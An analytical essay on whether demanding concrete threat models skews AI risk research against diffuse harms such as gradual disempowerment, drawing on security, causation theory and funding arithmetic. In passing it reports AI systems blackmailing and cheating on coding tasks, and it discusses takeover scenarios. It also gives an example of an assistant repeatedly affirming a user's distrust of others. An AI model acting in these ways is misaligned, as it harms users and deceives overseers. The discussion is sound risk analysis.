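# Whether Demanding Concrete Threat Models Biases Attention Against Diffuse Harms

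## What a concrete threat model is and what the objection says

A threat model is an account of how a harm could come about: its source, the steps that lead to it, and the damage done. Computer security specialists developed the practice in the 1990s to decide which attacks on a system to defend against. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence now also use it to decide which risks deserve research, testing or regulation. They often apply a concreteness requirement, under which a worry gets attention only once someone has produced a threat model for it.

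Critics object that the rule is not neutral between kinds of harm. A discrete harm, such as the poisoning of a reservoir or the hacking of a power station, is an identifiable event that investigators can trace to a particular source. A diffuse harm builds up from many contributions, none of which would cause it alone, as when exhaust from a million cars pollutes a city's air. Diffuse harms can be severe or fast, since the word describes the causes rather than the damage. The critics allege screening bias, meaning that the rule leads people to neglect a class of risks more than their size, likelihood and tractability justify.

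### From safes to AI

Schneier argued in *Attack Trees* (1999) that calling a computer system secure means little without specifying whom it is secure from. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, and branches into the ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives (pick the lock, or learn the combination), and others are steps that the attacker must take together. The analyst assigns a cost to each elementary step. A set of alternatives costs as much as its cheapest member, and a set of joint steps costs their sum, so the figure at the top of the tree is the cost of the cheapest attack. In the safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. If that person is paid enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, because the attacker will presumably hire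 thugs instead.

Which branches matter depends on the attacker. Bored graduate students rarely resort to bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals will spend heavily and risk jail. The exercise can also redirect attention to easier attacks. Users of the e-mail encryption program PGP worried about the length of their encryption keys, but Schneier's tree showed that recording a victim's keystrokes was far easier than breaking a key of any length in use.

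Schneier did not invent the idea. In *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, Shostack credits Ed Amoroso with work on attack trees in 1994, and Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg with STRIDE, a 1999 scheme that sorts attacks into types so that engineers can search for them methodically. Microsoft adopted STRIDE in 2002, according to a survey of methods by the Software Engineering Institute. Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that papers of that era routinely covered threat actors and assets. Kohnfelder and Garg added a structure for the search itself. All of this work involves an opponent, and the official US definition still does. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a way of assessing risk by modelling both the attack and the defence of something like a host, an application or a piece of data.

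AI researchers adopted the method in two versions, only one of which still includes an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes threat modelling as an adaptation from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts ask how various threat actors might use an advanced model to do harm, and map the pathways from the model to the outcome. The Forum's later guidance on hacking, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), covers the attacker in more detail, including the tools and skills an attack needs, the range of attackers from novices to well-resourced professional groups, and the intentions in scope.

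Researchers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, needed a different kind of threat model, because the danger they had in mind might come from a system that nobody was misusing. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to catastrophe. In Shah's example, which involves no attacker, a system keeps its skills when the world changes, say in a pandemic, but no longer does what people want. Shah also conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples. By November 2022 a collection of posts on the subject had appeared, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, one of those posts, sorted existing threat models by technical cause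 and by path to catastrophe, to help with choosing research projects.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) says the distinction is important because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

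### A pathogen and a slow handover

Chin provides a convenient test by describing very different risks in the same three parts: a hazard, an event and a consequence. One such risk is that a malicious person makes a pathogen with AI's help. The hazard is a model with biological capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin classes this risk as intentional, human, single-agent and linear, with one person following one chain of steps.

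Researchers can also test a link in that chain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading language models of the time, with safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and a pooled estimate made after the fact put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For biology tasks done at a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight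 and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts.

These figures apply to the models that the two teams tested, and newer models may well do better. The experimenters knew what to count because they had a concrete threat model, and the count could have come out either way. Together, the two results suggest that novices in 2025 struggled more with the hands-on work than with the knowledge it required.

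The leading example of a diffuse AI risk comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared at a major machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through votes and purchases, but more because these systems have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI does the work more cheaply, these systems will stop needing people and lose the pressure to keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to heed their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

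Nobody has to intend any of this. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a government that keeps human officials falls behind its rivals. Losses in one system also spread to the others, since companies with growing economic power can use it to shape law and public opinion. If the process runs its course, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Some writers would call this a structural risk, which arises from incentives and circumstances and would remain even if any one agent behaved differently.

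Entered on the same form, the two risks look like this:

| Blank | Novice helped to make a pathogen | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A malicious person with a capable model | Firms, states and individuals, each following local incentives |
| What is at stake | Lives | Human influence over economy, culture and state |
| Steps | Design, production, release | AI replaces people; institutions need people less; influence weakens, and each loss makes others likelier |
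| Event | Release of the agent | No clear onset; Chin enters the displacement of human labour |
| Damage | Mass injury and death | Loss of autonomy, at worst of the means to live |
| What to measure | Whether novices with AI get further than novices without it | Candidates such as AI's share of national income, with no agreed danger level |

The right-hand column does have entries, so it would be unfair to Kulveit and colleagues to treat diffuse risks as vague unease, but the entries are of a different kind. The source is many actors, and the steps are tendencies without dates or places. Kulveit and colleagues list possible indicators but admit that they lack external reference points for many of these systems. Familiar indicators could also mislead, since output might grow quickly while human influence shrank. The blank for an event fits diffuse risks worst. Chin's historical precedent for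 gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares and most of the loss was recovered, all in under half an hour. Chin chose it because the underlying shift to automated trading took years. That is a fair reason, but even Chin, who is sympathetic to the concern, chose a precedent with a date and a time.

A sceptic can also ask why shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning office by opposing the whole development. The steps don't answer either question. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that the most convincing versions of the story depend either on misaligned AI or on power becoming concentrated in a few people's hands. If that is right, the convincing part of the diffuse risk consists largely of risks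 that already have their own threat models, and the blanks in the right-hand column are due more to a weakness in the argument than to a fault in the form.

### Three demands

Someone who asks for "a concrete threat model" is asking for three things: an actor, meaning who or what would cause the harm; a pathway, meaning the causal steps from source to harm; and an observable, meaning what people could measure to show whether the harm is occurring.

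The pathogen case meets all three, which makes them easy to confuse. Other AI risks meet only some of them. A sudden takeover by a superintelligent system has an obvious actor, but Chin notes that arguments for this scenario typically leave out the physical pathway and present catastrophe as the default result. The carbon emissions of data centres have a well-understood pathway, and engineers can meter them, but there is no actor whose removal would end the problem. Someone who insists on an actor will therefore keep the takeover and drop the emissions, while someone who insists on a pathway will do the opposite.

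Each demand can also be strict or lenient. "Who or what" could mean only a person with a motive, or it could include competition between firms. Nobody insists on a complete pathway, even for discrete risks. One company acknowledges, in a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that its threat scenarios cover only an essential part of the route to catastrophe.

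Asking a threat model to name an actor is useful because the remedy can depend on the actor. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, illustrates this with bioweapons. Openly released AI models look dangerous if the worry is terrorists, but open release may help the defenders if the worry is states, which will have the models anyway. Ngo nevertheless wants to stop asking whether humans or AIs are in charge, and proposes studying "misaligned coalitions" of both that try to grab power illegitimately. This loosens the demand for an actor, but gradual disempowerment would still not meet it, because in that scenario nobody has to be trying to grab power.

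### The objection as a testable claim

Stated so that evidence could count against it, the objection runs: of two risks with equal expected harm and equal tractability, the discrete one passes the concreteness requirement more often. Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Tractability is the share of that harm which a given amount of work would remove. With h for the first and t for the second, the claim is

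P(pass | discrete, h, t) > P(pass | diffuse, h, t).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one risk is a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and another is a near-certainty that small decisions by 10,000 firms will cause 1,000 deaths across a country. Expected deaths are about 1,000 in each case, and suppose a million dollars of research would halve either figure. A funder who pays for research on the attack but rejects the other risk because nobody can name a culprit is showing the bias. One such funder is little evidence for the claim, which is about how these decisions are generally made.

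The objection is often confused with three weaker claims. The first is that diffuse harms are harder to study. That may well be true, but it would make them less tractable, which may be a good reason to give them less attention. The second is that diffuse harms get less attention. This could be because they are smaller or less likely, or because the public is more interested in harms with a clear culprit, in which case attention would be just as uneven if nobody asked for a threat model. The third is that diffuse harms deserve more attention than they get. This is a judgement about priorities, and someone could hold it while thinking it fair to require a threat model.

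Much of the dispute concerns the difficulty of finding concrete and diffuse harms that are equally likely and equally tractable. A defender of the requirement can argue that a missing pathway is itself evidence that the harm is unlikely, and that a risk with no known steps offers nowhere to intervene. If so, few harms will match in likelihood and tractability but differ in concreteness, and any bias will do little damage. The critic has to find such pairs, or show that diffuse risks fail the requirement because they lack something, such as a culprit, that affects neither how likely they are nor how easily they can be remedied.

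No single kind of evidence can show whether demanding concrete threat models biases attention against diffuse harms. Theory can show how a bias would arise, but not how large it is. Experimenters can hold the harm equal and vary only the culprit, which is very nearly the comparison the claim calls for, but funders and safety teams may not judge as experimental subjects do. The histories of tobacco, climate change and financial crises show how real institutions dealt with diffuse harms, and can reveal which of the three demands, if any, caused delay, but people chose these cases knowing how they ended. A count of past warnings helps correct for this, since a rule that held back three sound warnings along with a hundred baseless ones may have been a good rule. Company frameworks, laws and risk catalogues show which risks the present rules include and what reasons their drafters gave, but not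 how much harm lies in the risks left out. Data on how people use AI systems bear mainly on the demand that harms be observable. If researchers can measure a diffuse harm as it builds up, that demand is no barrier in principle, though it is unclear whether anyone will pay for the measurement before somebody has supplied a threat model.

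## Why requiring an actor and a pathway could screen out diffuse harms

When a technology does harm, people usually look for whoever or whatever acted last. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this habit had narrowed the study of AI risk. Most analysts sorted the dangers into misuse, where a person uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both labels direct attention to the last step in the causal chain and to remedies that act on it, such as ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits.

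A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows what an investigator can miss by stopping after identifying an actor. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. An investigator could name the engineers as the actor, but other engineers under the same pressure might well have done the same.

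Zwetsloot and Dafoe base their idea of structural risk on a thought experiment. They imagine that one agent had behaved differently and ask how much the risk would have fallen. In a case of misuse, it would have fallen a lot if the malicious person had acted differently, and in a typical accident the same is true of a careless engineer. A structural risk would barely have fallen whichever single agent had changed course, although it might have fallen steeply if many had changed together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

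Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped start and widen a war that many states entered defensively. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped states track one another's submarines and missiles, each government might fear losing its ability to strike back. Even a well-meaning leader would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting fighting might not involve AI at all.

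*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) describes how attention followed the culprit in the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The scandal centred on the illegal sharing and use of personal data, so regulators and the public concentrated on data sharing, and others remained free to use AI for targeted political messages. The case is consistent with screening bias but doesn't establish it, because regulators may have found illegal data sharing easier to stop, and the paper gives no estimate of the harm that targeted messages do.

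Structural risk is also hard to define. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective that can be applied to any risk. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, one of the post's writers went further and called most of this unnecessary abstraction, arguing that harm usually comes from some mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

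Requiring an actor is useful even where the actor is only part of the explanation, because looking past the last actor in a chain of causes can excuse that actor too easily. In the discussion under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but replied that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

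### Stories with an interchangeable cast

Critch (2021) extended the argument from actors to pathways in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if somebody distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front, who choose the route, may change several times on the way.

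The AI example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and gradually stop needing people. Critch tells several versions of the story. In the first, software replaces managers before engineers, and companies abandon banks for digital currencies. In another, software replaces engineers first, and in a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends with the companies using up resources that people need to live. Competition drives all of them, as it drives gradual disempowerment.

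When analysts must supply a pathway, each detail they add about who automates what, and when, makes the pathway easier to examine but less likely to occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the production web could form in 50 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance. The total chance that it forms would be 50%, but a reviewer who reads one detailed scenario would see a 1% risk and might reasonably set it aside.

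Critch's stories illustrate the argument without showing that the ending is likely. Their varied details matter only if competition really does push events toward the same outcome, and somebody would have to show that for the industries in question. A story that ends the same way whoever acts is also hard to refute. Critch declines to offer solutions, arguing that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. That is true, and it is a fair answer to someone who doubts that the problem exists, but a funder with a limited budget also needs to know what the money would achieve.

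Other researchers argue more generally that AI systems can be dangerous together even when each is acceptable alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures and network effects, that are largely independent of the individual agents' goals. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) likewise argues that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective dynamics. If so, a safety team could test every system separately, find none at fault and still miss the harm.

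Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, gave such harms a place in a classification of society-wide risks. Their decision tree sorts a harm by asking about the people who created the technology:

| Question, in order | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
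| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they primarily state actors? | Criminal weaponisation |

If the answer to every question is yes, the harm counts as state weaponisation. The questions after the first apply only to harms with an identifiable creator, so an analyst who starts at the second question gets five plausible types of risk and no sign that anything is missing. Critch and Russell describe the first branch as a hedge against this omission.

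In one of Critch and Russell's stories for that branch, the harm has a definite pathway but no obvious culprit, like the carbon emissions of data centres. Employers use a freely available algorithm to predict whether job applicants are likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past convicts can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to prioritise investigations, news of the arrests reaches social media, and the algorithm learns from it to rate those people as still more likely to be arrested. Each step could be checked, but the lack of a culprit is more debatable than Critch and Russell allow, since a team of scientists built the algorithm in the story and a determined reader could hold them accountable. Chin similarly drew a pathway for gradual loss of control while recording the responsible entity only as "variable".

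### Why the but-for test fails

The demand for an actor rests on a test of causation that lawyers use. An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Ben runs a red light and hits Alice's car. The car would be undamaged if Ben had stopped, so running the light was a necessary cause of the damage.

The test breaks down when a harm has more contributions than it needs. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Switch any one vote and the candidate still wins by 10 to 1, so no vote is a but-for cause of the victory, although nothing except votes produced it. A forest fire that lightning or a dropped match would have started alone works in the same way. Halpern writes it as

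FF = max(L, MD),

where FF, L and MD stand for the fire, the lightning and the match, and each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When both L and MD are 1, setting either of them to 0 leaves the fire at 1.

One fix is to treat responsibility as a matter of degree, as Chockler and Halpern proposed in *Responsibility and Blame*. A contribution's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that contribution. In the 11–0 election, one vote becomes decisive only if five other voters switch, making the result 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, N is 0, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

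Under the formula, each contributor's responsibility shrinks as the number of contributors grows. Suppose that a lake turns toxic once 600 farms drain fertiliser into it, and that 1,000 farms do so. 400 farms would have to stop before any one of the remaining farms made a difference, so each farm has a degree of responsibility of 1/401, even though the lake is just as toxic as if a single factory had poisoned it.

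Legal scholars have their own repair for the but-for test. In 1985, Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recommends this test to the Scottish courts. Any six of the 11 votes were enough to win, and each vote is necessary to some group of six, so all 11 count as causes, as do the farms. Diffuse harms can therefore have causes even when the but-for test identifies none. But these repairs do little for someone who wants a threat model to include an actor in order to know whom to stop, because they would produce a list of 1,000 farms.

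Some diffuse harms pass the but-for test and still go unnoticed. Critch and Russell mention lead in food, which can gradually damage mental health even when the amount in any one meal is too small to notice. Each meal is a but-for cause of a small share of the damage. Competition adds another difficulty because rivals replace whoever drops out. The philosopher Dale Jamieson made a related point about climate change by starting with a stolen bicycle and changing the example step by step until there was no thief.

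These cases need different remedies. A farm that stops draining fertiliser does no good until 400 others stop too, while each meal without lead does a little good at once. Where competition is the problem, a rule may have to bind every company to have any effect.

A contributor also can't be sure in advance of making no difference. Analysts write threat models before the harm occurs, when nobody knows how many others will contribute. Halpern's measure of blame fits that situation better than the but-for test. It is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they know or ought to know. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle is loaded and no marksman knows which, each has a blame of 1/10, though nine of them had no effect on the prisoner.

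These calculations also depend on which variables the analyst included. Halpern notes that if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused a patient's lung cancer. Similarly, if a threat model lists an attacker, a capability and a target but not competitive pressure, reviewers cannot use it to identify that pressure as a cause. The pathway will look complete, and nothing in it will prompt a reviewer to ask about incentives.

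### Harm that depends on a history

Observable evidence can be as hard to supply as an actor. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use when they judge safety by vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They imagine somebody who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited, so a reviewer who checks the replies separately would approve them all. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts.

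Li and colleagues give three reasons for the neglect of diffuse harms: salience, attribution and measurement. People can easily picture a pandemic, and a reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but someone's shrinking willingness to hear other views leaves no comparable record. Cause is also hard to establish, since a person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because they were already becoming isolated. Testers can score outputs by a repeatable procedure, but researchers who study people over time have to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and their average result may hide harm to a group.

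Not all of these sources of bias support the charge against the concreteness requirement. Salience would skew attention even if nobody asked for a threat model. The difficulty of attributing diffuse harms does count against requiring an actor and a pathway, and the difficulty of measuring them counts against requiring an observable. But both difficulties also make research slower and more expensive, so a defender of the requirement can cite them as reasons why diffuse risks are less tractable.

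Li and colleagues make a modest claim. They don't rank accumulating harms above existential ones or assume that repeated use is harmful, and they offer the distrustful user as an illustration rather than as evidence. They answer the objection that long studies are costly and may delay useful products by saying that the evidence should match the product's purpose and how plausible the mechanism of harm is. A tool for one isolated task needs less study than a permanent personal adviser. Since this reply relies on a plausible mechanism, Li and colleagues in effect keep a lenient version of the pathway demand.

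If most large-scale AI risks were diffuse, strictly requiring an actor and a pathway would exclude many of them. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic documents and concluded that systemic risks, which the EU defines as large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. This finding deserves somewhat less weight because the search terms included "structural risk" and "systemic harm", which would favour papers about diffuse harms, and because the review did not assess how plausible any of the risks were.

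### Screening pathways one at a time

Suppose a funder stops requiring an actor and asks only for pathways serious enough to be worth studying. Arithmetic alone can still create a bias against diffuse harms. Risk A has one pathway, with 200 expected deaths. Risk B has 100 pathways with 2 expected deaths each, also 200 in total. If the funder considers only pathways with more than 50 expected deaths, A passes and all of B's pathways fail. Both risks would pass if the funder applied the same threshold to each risk's total.

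More generally, a risk with H expected deaths, divided equally among n pathways, passes a threshold of c deaths per pathway only if

H/n > c, or n < H/c.

If H is 200 and c is 50, the risk passes when it has three pathways or fewer. Dividing the same harm among four pathways puts each at exactly 50, which excludes the whole risk even though the total harm is unchanged.

The number of pathways depends partly on how people describe them. An analyst could combine the hundred pathways of B into one, "companies cut safety checks to keep up with rivals", which has 200 expected deaths and passes easily. Another analyst could split A by country, weapon and laboratory method until no branch exceeded 50. A bias against diffuse harms would result only if people combined the branches of discrete risks more readily than those of diffuse ones.

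There is some reason to expect that requiring an actor and a pathway could screen out diffuse harms. An attacker's goal gives the analyst a heading under which to group every route to it, as in Schneier's attack trees, but a harm that nobody intends has no such goal. Safety engineers avoid this problem by using fault trees, which, as Critch and Russell explain, start from the outcome to be avoided. An analyst who started with the 200 deaths and worked backwards would find the branches of B under a single heading. Analysts can therefore correct this particular bias within concrete threat modelling.

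Regulators have faced a version of this problem for decades. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, found that American agencies widely use cutoffs below which they treat a probability as too small to matter, such as an added individual cancer risk of one in a million. Adler groups these cutoffs with procedures that ignore improbable causal models. These rules concern probabilities rather than expected deaths, but they too can be applied to the parts of a harm or to the whole.

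*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that probability cutoffs for ignoring risks either require people to ignore risks they should not ignore, even a person's certain death, or are unusable by ordinary people with limited information. Suppose there are a million mutually exclusive ways for someone to die, each with a one-in-a-million chance. A regulator who dismisses every chance of that size will dismiss them all, even though the person is certain to die. Adding the chances together avoids this mistake but requires knowing about all of them.

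The risk researchers Aven and Seif, however, defend cutoffs as a useful way of handling risk in practice, according to Stefánsson and Lundgren's *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Screening AI risks by their totals would also have drawbacks. The funder would need a reasonably complete list of B's pathways, and an advocate could push the total for almost any worry over the threshold by adding enough speculative pathways.

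### When the discrete risk deserves the money

A and B can deserve different amounts of money even though their totals are equal. Suppose a million dollars of work would remove 30% of A, preventing 60 expected deaths, but only 3% of B, preventing 6. A funder who chooses A then prevents ten times as many deaths. The threshold that excluded B led to the right choice, and the funder has shown no bias, because A is more tractable.

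Google DeepMind gives much the same reason for its priorities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did (Dafoe is also a co-author of this paper), but put them out of scope because each often needs its own approach and many require norms and institutions that a developer is poorly placed to create. They add that much of their technical work will help with structural risks anyway.

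The two reasons have different implications. If every structural risk needs its own solution, work on B will take a lot of effort no matter who does it. If the difficulty is that a company can't create institutions, then 3% may be the right figure for a company and much too low for a government. An AI developer could then reasonably leave B to others, but governments and charitable funders would be wrong to copy the developer's priorities. Shah and colleagues offer no figures for governments or charitable funders.

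The 3% also deserves a closer look. One way to arrive at it is to eliminate three of B's hundred pathways completely and leave the other 97 alone. But the pathways may have a common cause, such as competitive pressure, and work on that cause could weaken all of them together:

| Use of the same million dollars | Share of the risk removed | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 30% | 60 |
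| Risk B, three pathways eliminated | 3% | 6 |
| Risk B, every pathway cut by a third | 33% | 67 |

In the last case the funder should choose B. Critch thinks such cases occur, and notes that talking a whole group out of going to a restaurant is sometimes easier than holding back one member. According to Critch and Russell, regulation in the United States now prevents the harm from lead in food without anyone tracing the damage to a particular meal.

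Changing a common cause can also be very hard. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it takes a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish those who cross them. No international authority can impose all this, though governments managed it with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. For many AI risks, nobody yet knows whether 3% or 33% is closer to the truth.

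Telling sound prioritising from bias requires knowing the expected harm of each risk, including harm through pathways nobody has written down, and how much of that harm the same organisation could remove with the same effort. It also requires knowing how the funder decided. If new evidence showed that work on B would remove 33% of the harm instead of 3%, a funder who was comparing tractability would switch to B. A funder who still rejected B because no single pathway exceeds 50 deaths would be applying a rule that ignores tractability, even though tractability was supposed to justify it. The rule might still be a sensible shortcut if diffuse risks were nearly always intractable, so we would also need to know how often they are.

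For AI, the closest thing to such figures comes from a survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that various AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, and another assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. For competitive dynamics, a structural risk, it fell from 16.6% to 7%, a proportionally larger drop. But the experts still put environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation above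 10%.

These numbers suggest that a risk isn't hopeless just because it is structural, but they don't measure tractability. The experts may have imagined different policies, with different costs, for different risks, and Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether an estimate fell a lot because the risk is easy to reduce or only because the estimate started high. They also warn that the experts may have found catastrophe easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic change. If so, the experts may have underestimated diffuse risks relative to discrete ones, and a funder who screened by totals would repeat the error.

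## The argument that research needs concrete threat models

The funder choosing between risks A and B had an advantage over most real funders, because somebody had already listed the pathways and counted the deaths. Defenders of the concreteness requirement say that threat models exist to provide this information, and that research on a risk can't properly begin without one. They argue that nobody can refute a vague story, choose a remedy without a pathway, or rank risks without details, and that vague risks often turn out to be familiar risks under a new name. Someone could accept all four arguments and still reject part of the requirement, because a good reason for demanding an observable may not justify demanding an actor.

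### Stories that nobody can refute

Suppose somebody warns that AI is gradually taking control away from people. If wages fall, that seems to confirm the warning. If wages rise, the person can reply that people are earning more while losing influence. Researchers can't test a warning that fits every result, and a field that accepts such warnings will add new worries every year without ever ruling any out.

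Gradual disempowerment is open to this criticism, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that output could grow while human influence shrank. But threat models of discrete harms can have the same defect. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on these grounds. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI built with methods like today's will kill everyone once it is more powerful than people. Their threat model has a very clear actor and specific events, and one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett and colleagues still call a theory functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and not about the weaker ones that come first. When chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained them to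 sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about what they want. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office means to poison everyone, when the cookies are consistent with a plot but aren't evidence of one.

Barnett and colleagues are not neutral, since they run a company and say that critics expect its work to destroy the world. A commenter objected that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, in which case good behaviour today is weak evidence that later systems will be safe. That is a reason not to dismiss the theory, but it doesn't make the theory easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares cited bad behaviour in existing systems, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues called the same behaviour distinctly human. These examples couldn't settle the dispute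 because the two sides hadn't agreed beforehand what an alien motive would look like.

A threat model can therefore have a named actor and an elaborate plot and still be impossible to refute. To make it refutable, someone has to state in advance what people would see if it were false, which is the observable demand. This supports the pathway demand only indirectly, because people who spell out the steps usually make claims that others can check. For example, in the discussion under *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, one participant doubted that ordinary people could live off investments, because most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anyone can check that claim about access, while the general worry about who will own AI companies is hard to test.

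### Finding somewhere to intervene

Describing the pathway to a harm shows people where they could interrupt it. Safety engineers have developed this idea further than most, and *Risk of What* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which AI harms their discipline should take on. System safety, which became widespread between the 1950s and the 1980s in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, aims to reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level. Harm in this field has traditionally meant physical damage to people, property or the environment, and Fearnley and colleagues want to add psychological harm.

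They illustrate the method with a bow-tie diagram. The engineer writes an unwanted event in the middle, here a chatbot producing toxic content. Causes go on the left, such as developers not monitoring the system enough, and consequences go on the right, such as major or minor psychological harm. The engineer then adds controls between the causes and the event that might prevent it, such as more testing by people who try to provoke the behaviour. Controls between the event and its consequences limit the damage, such as a cap on how much anyone can use the chatbot. The engineer can then check whether each control works.

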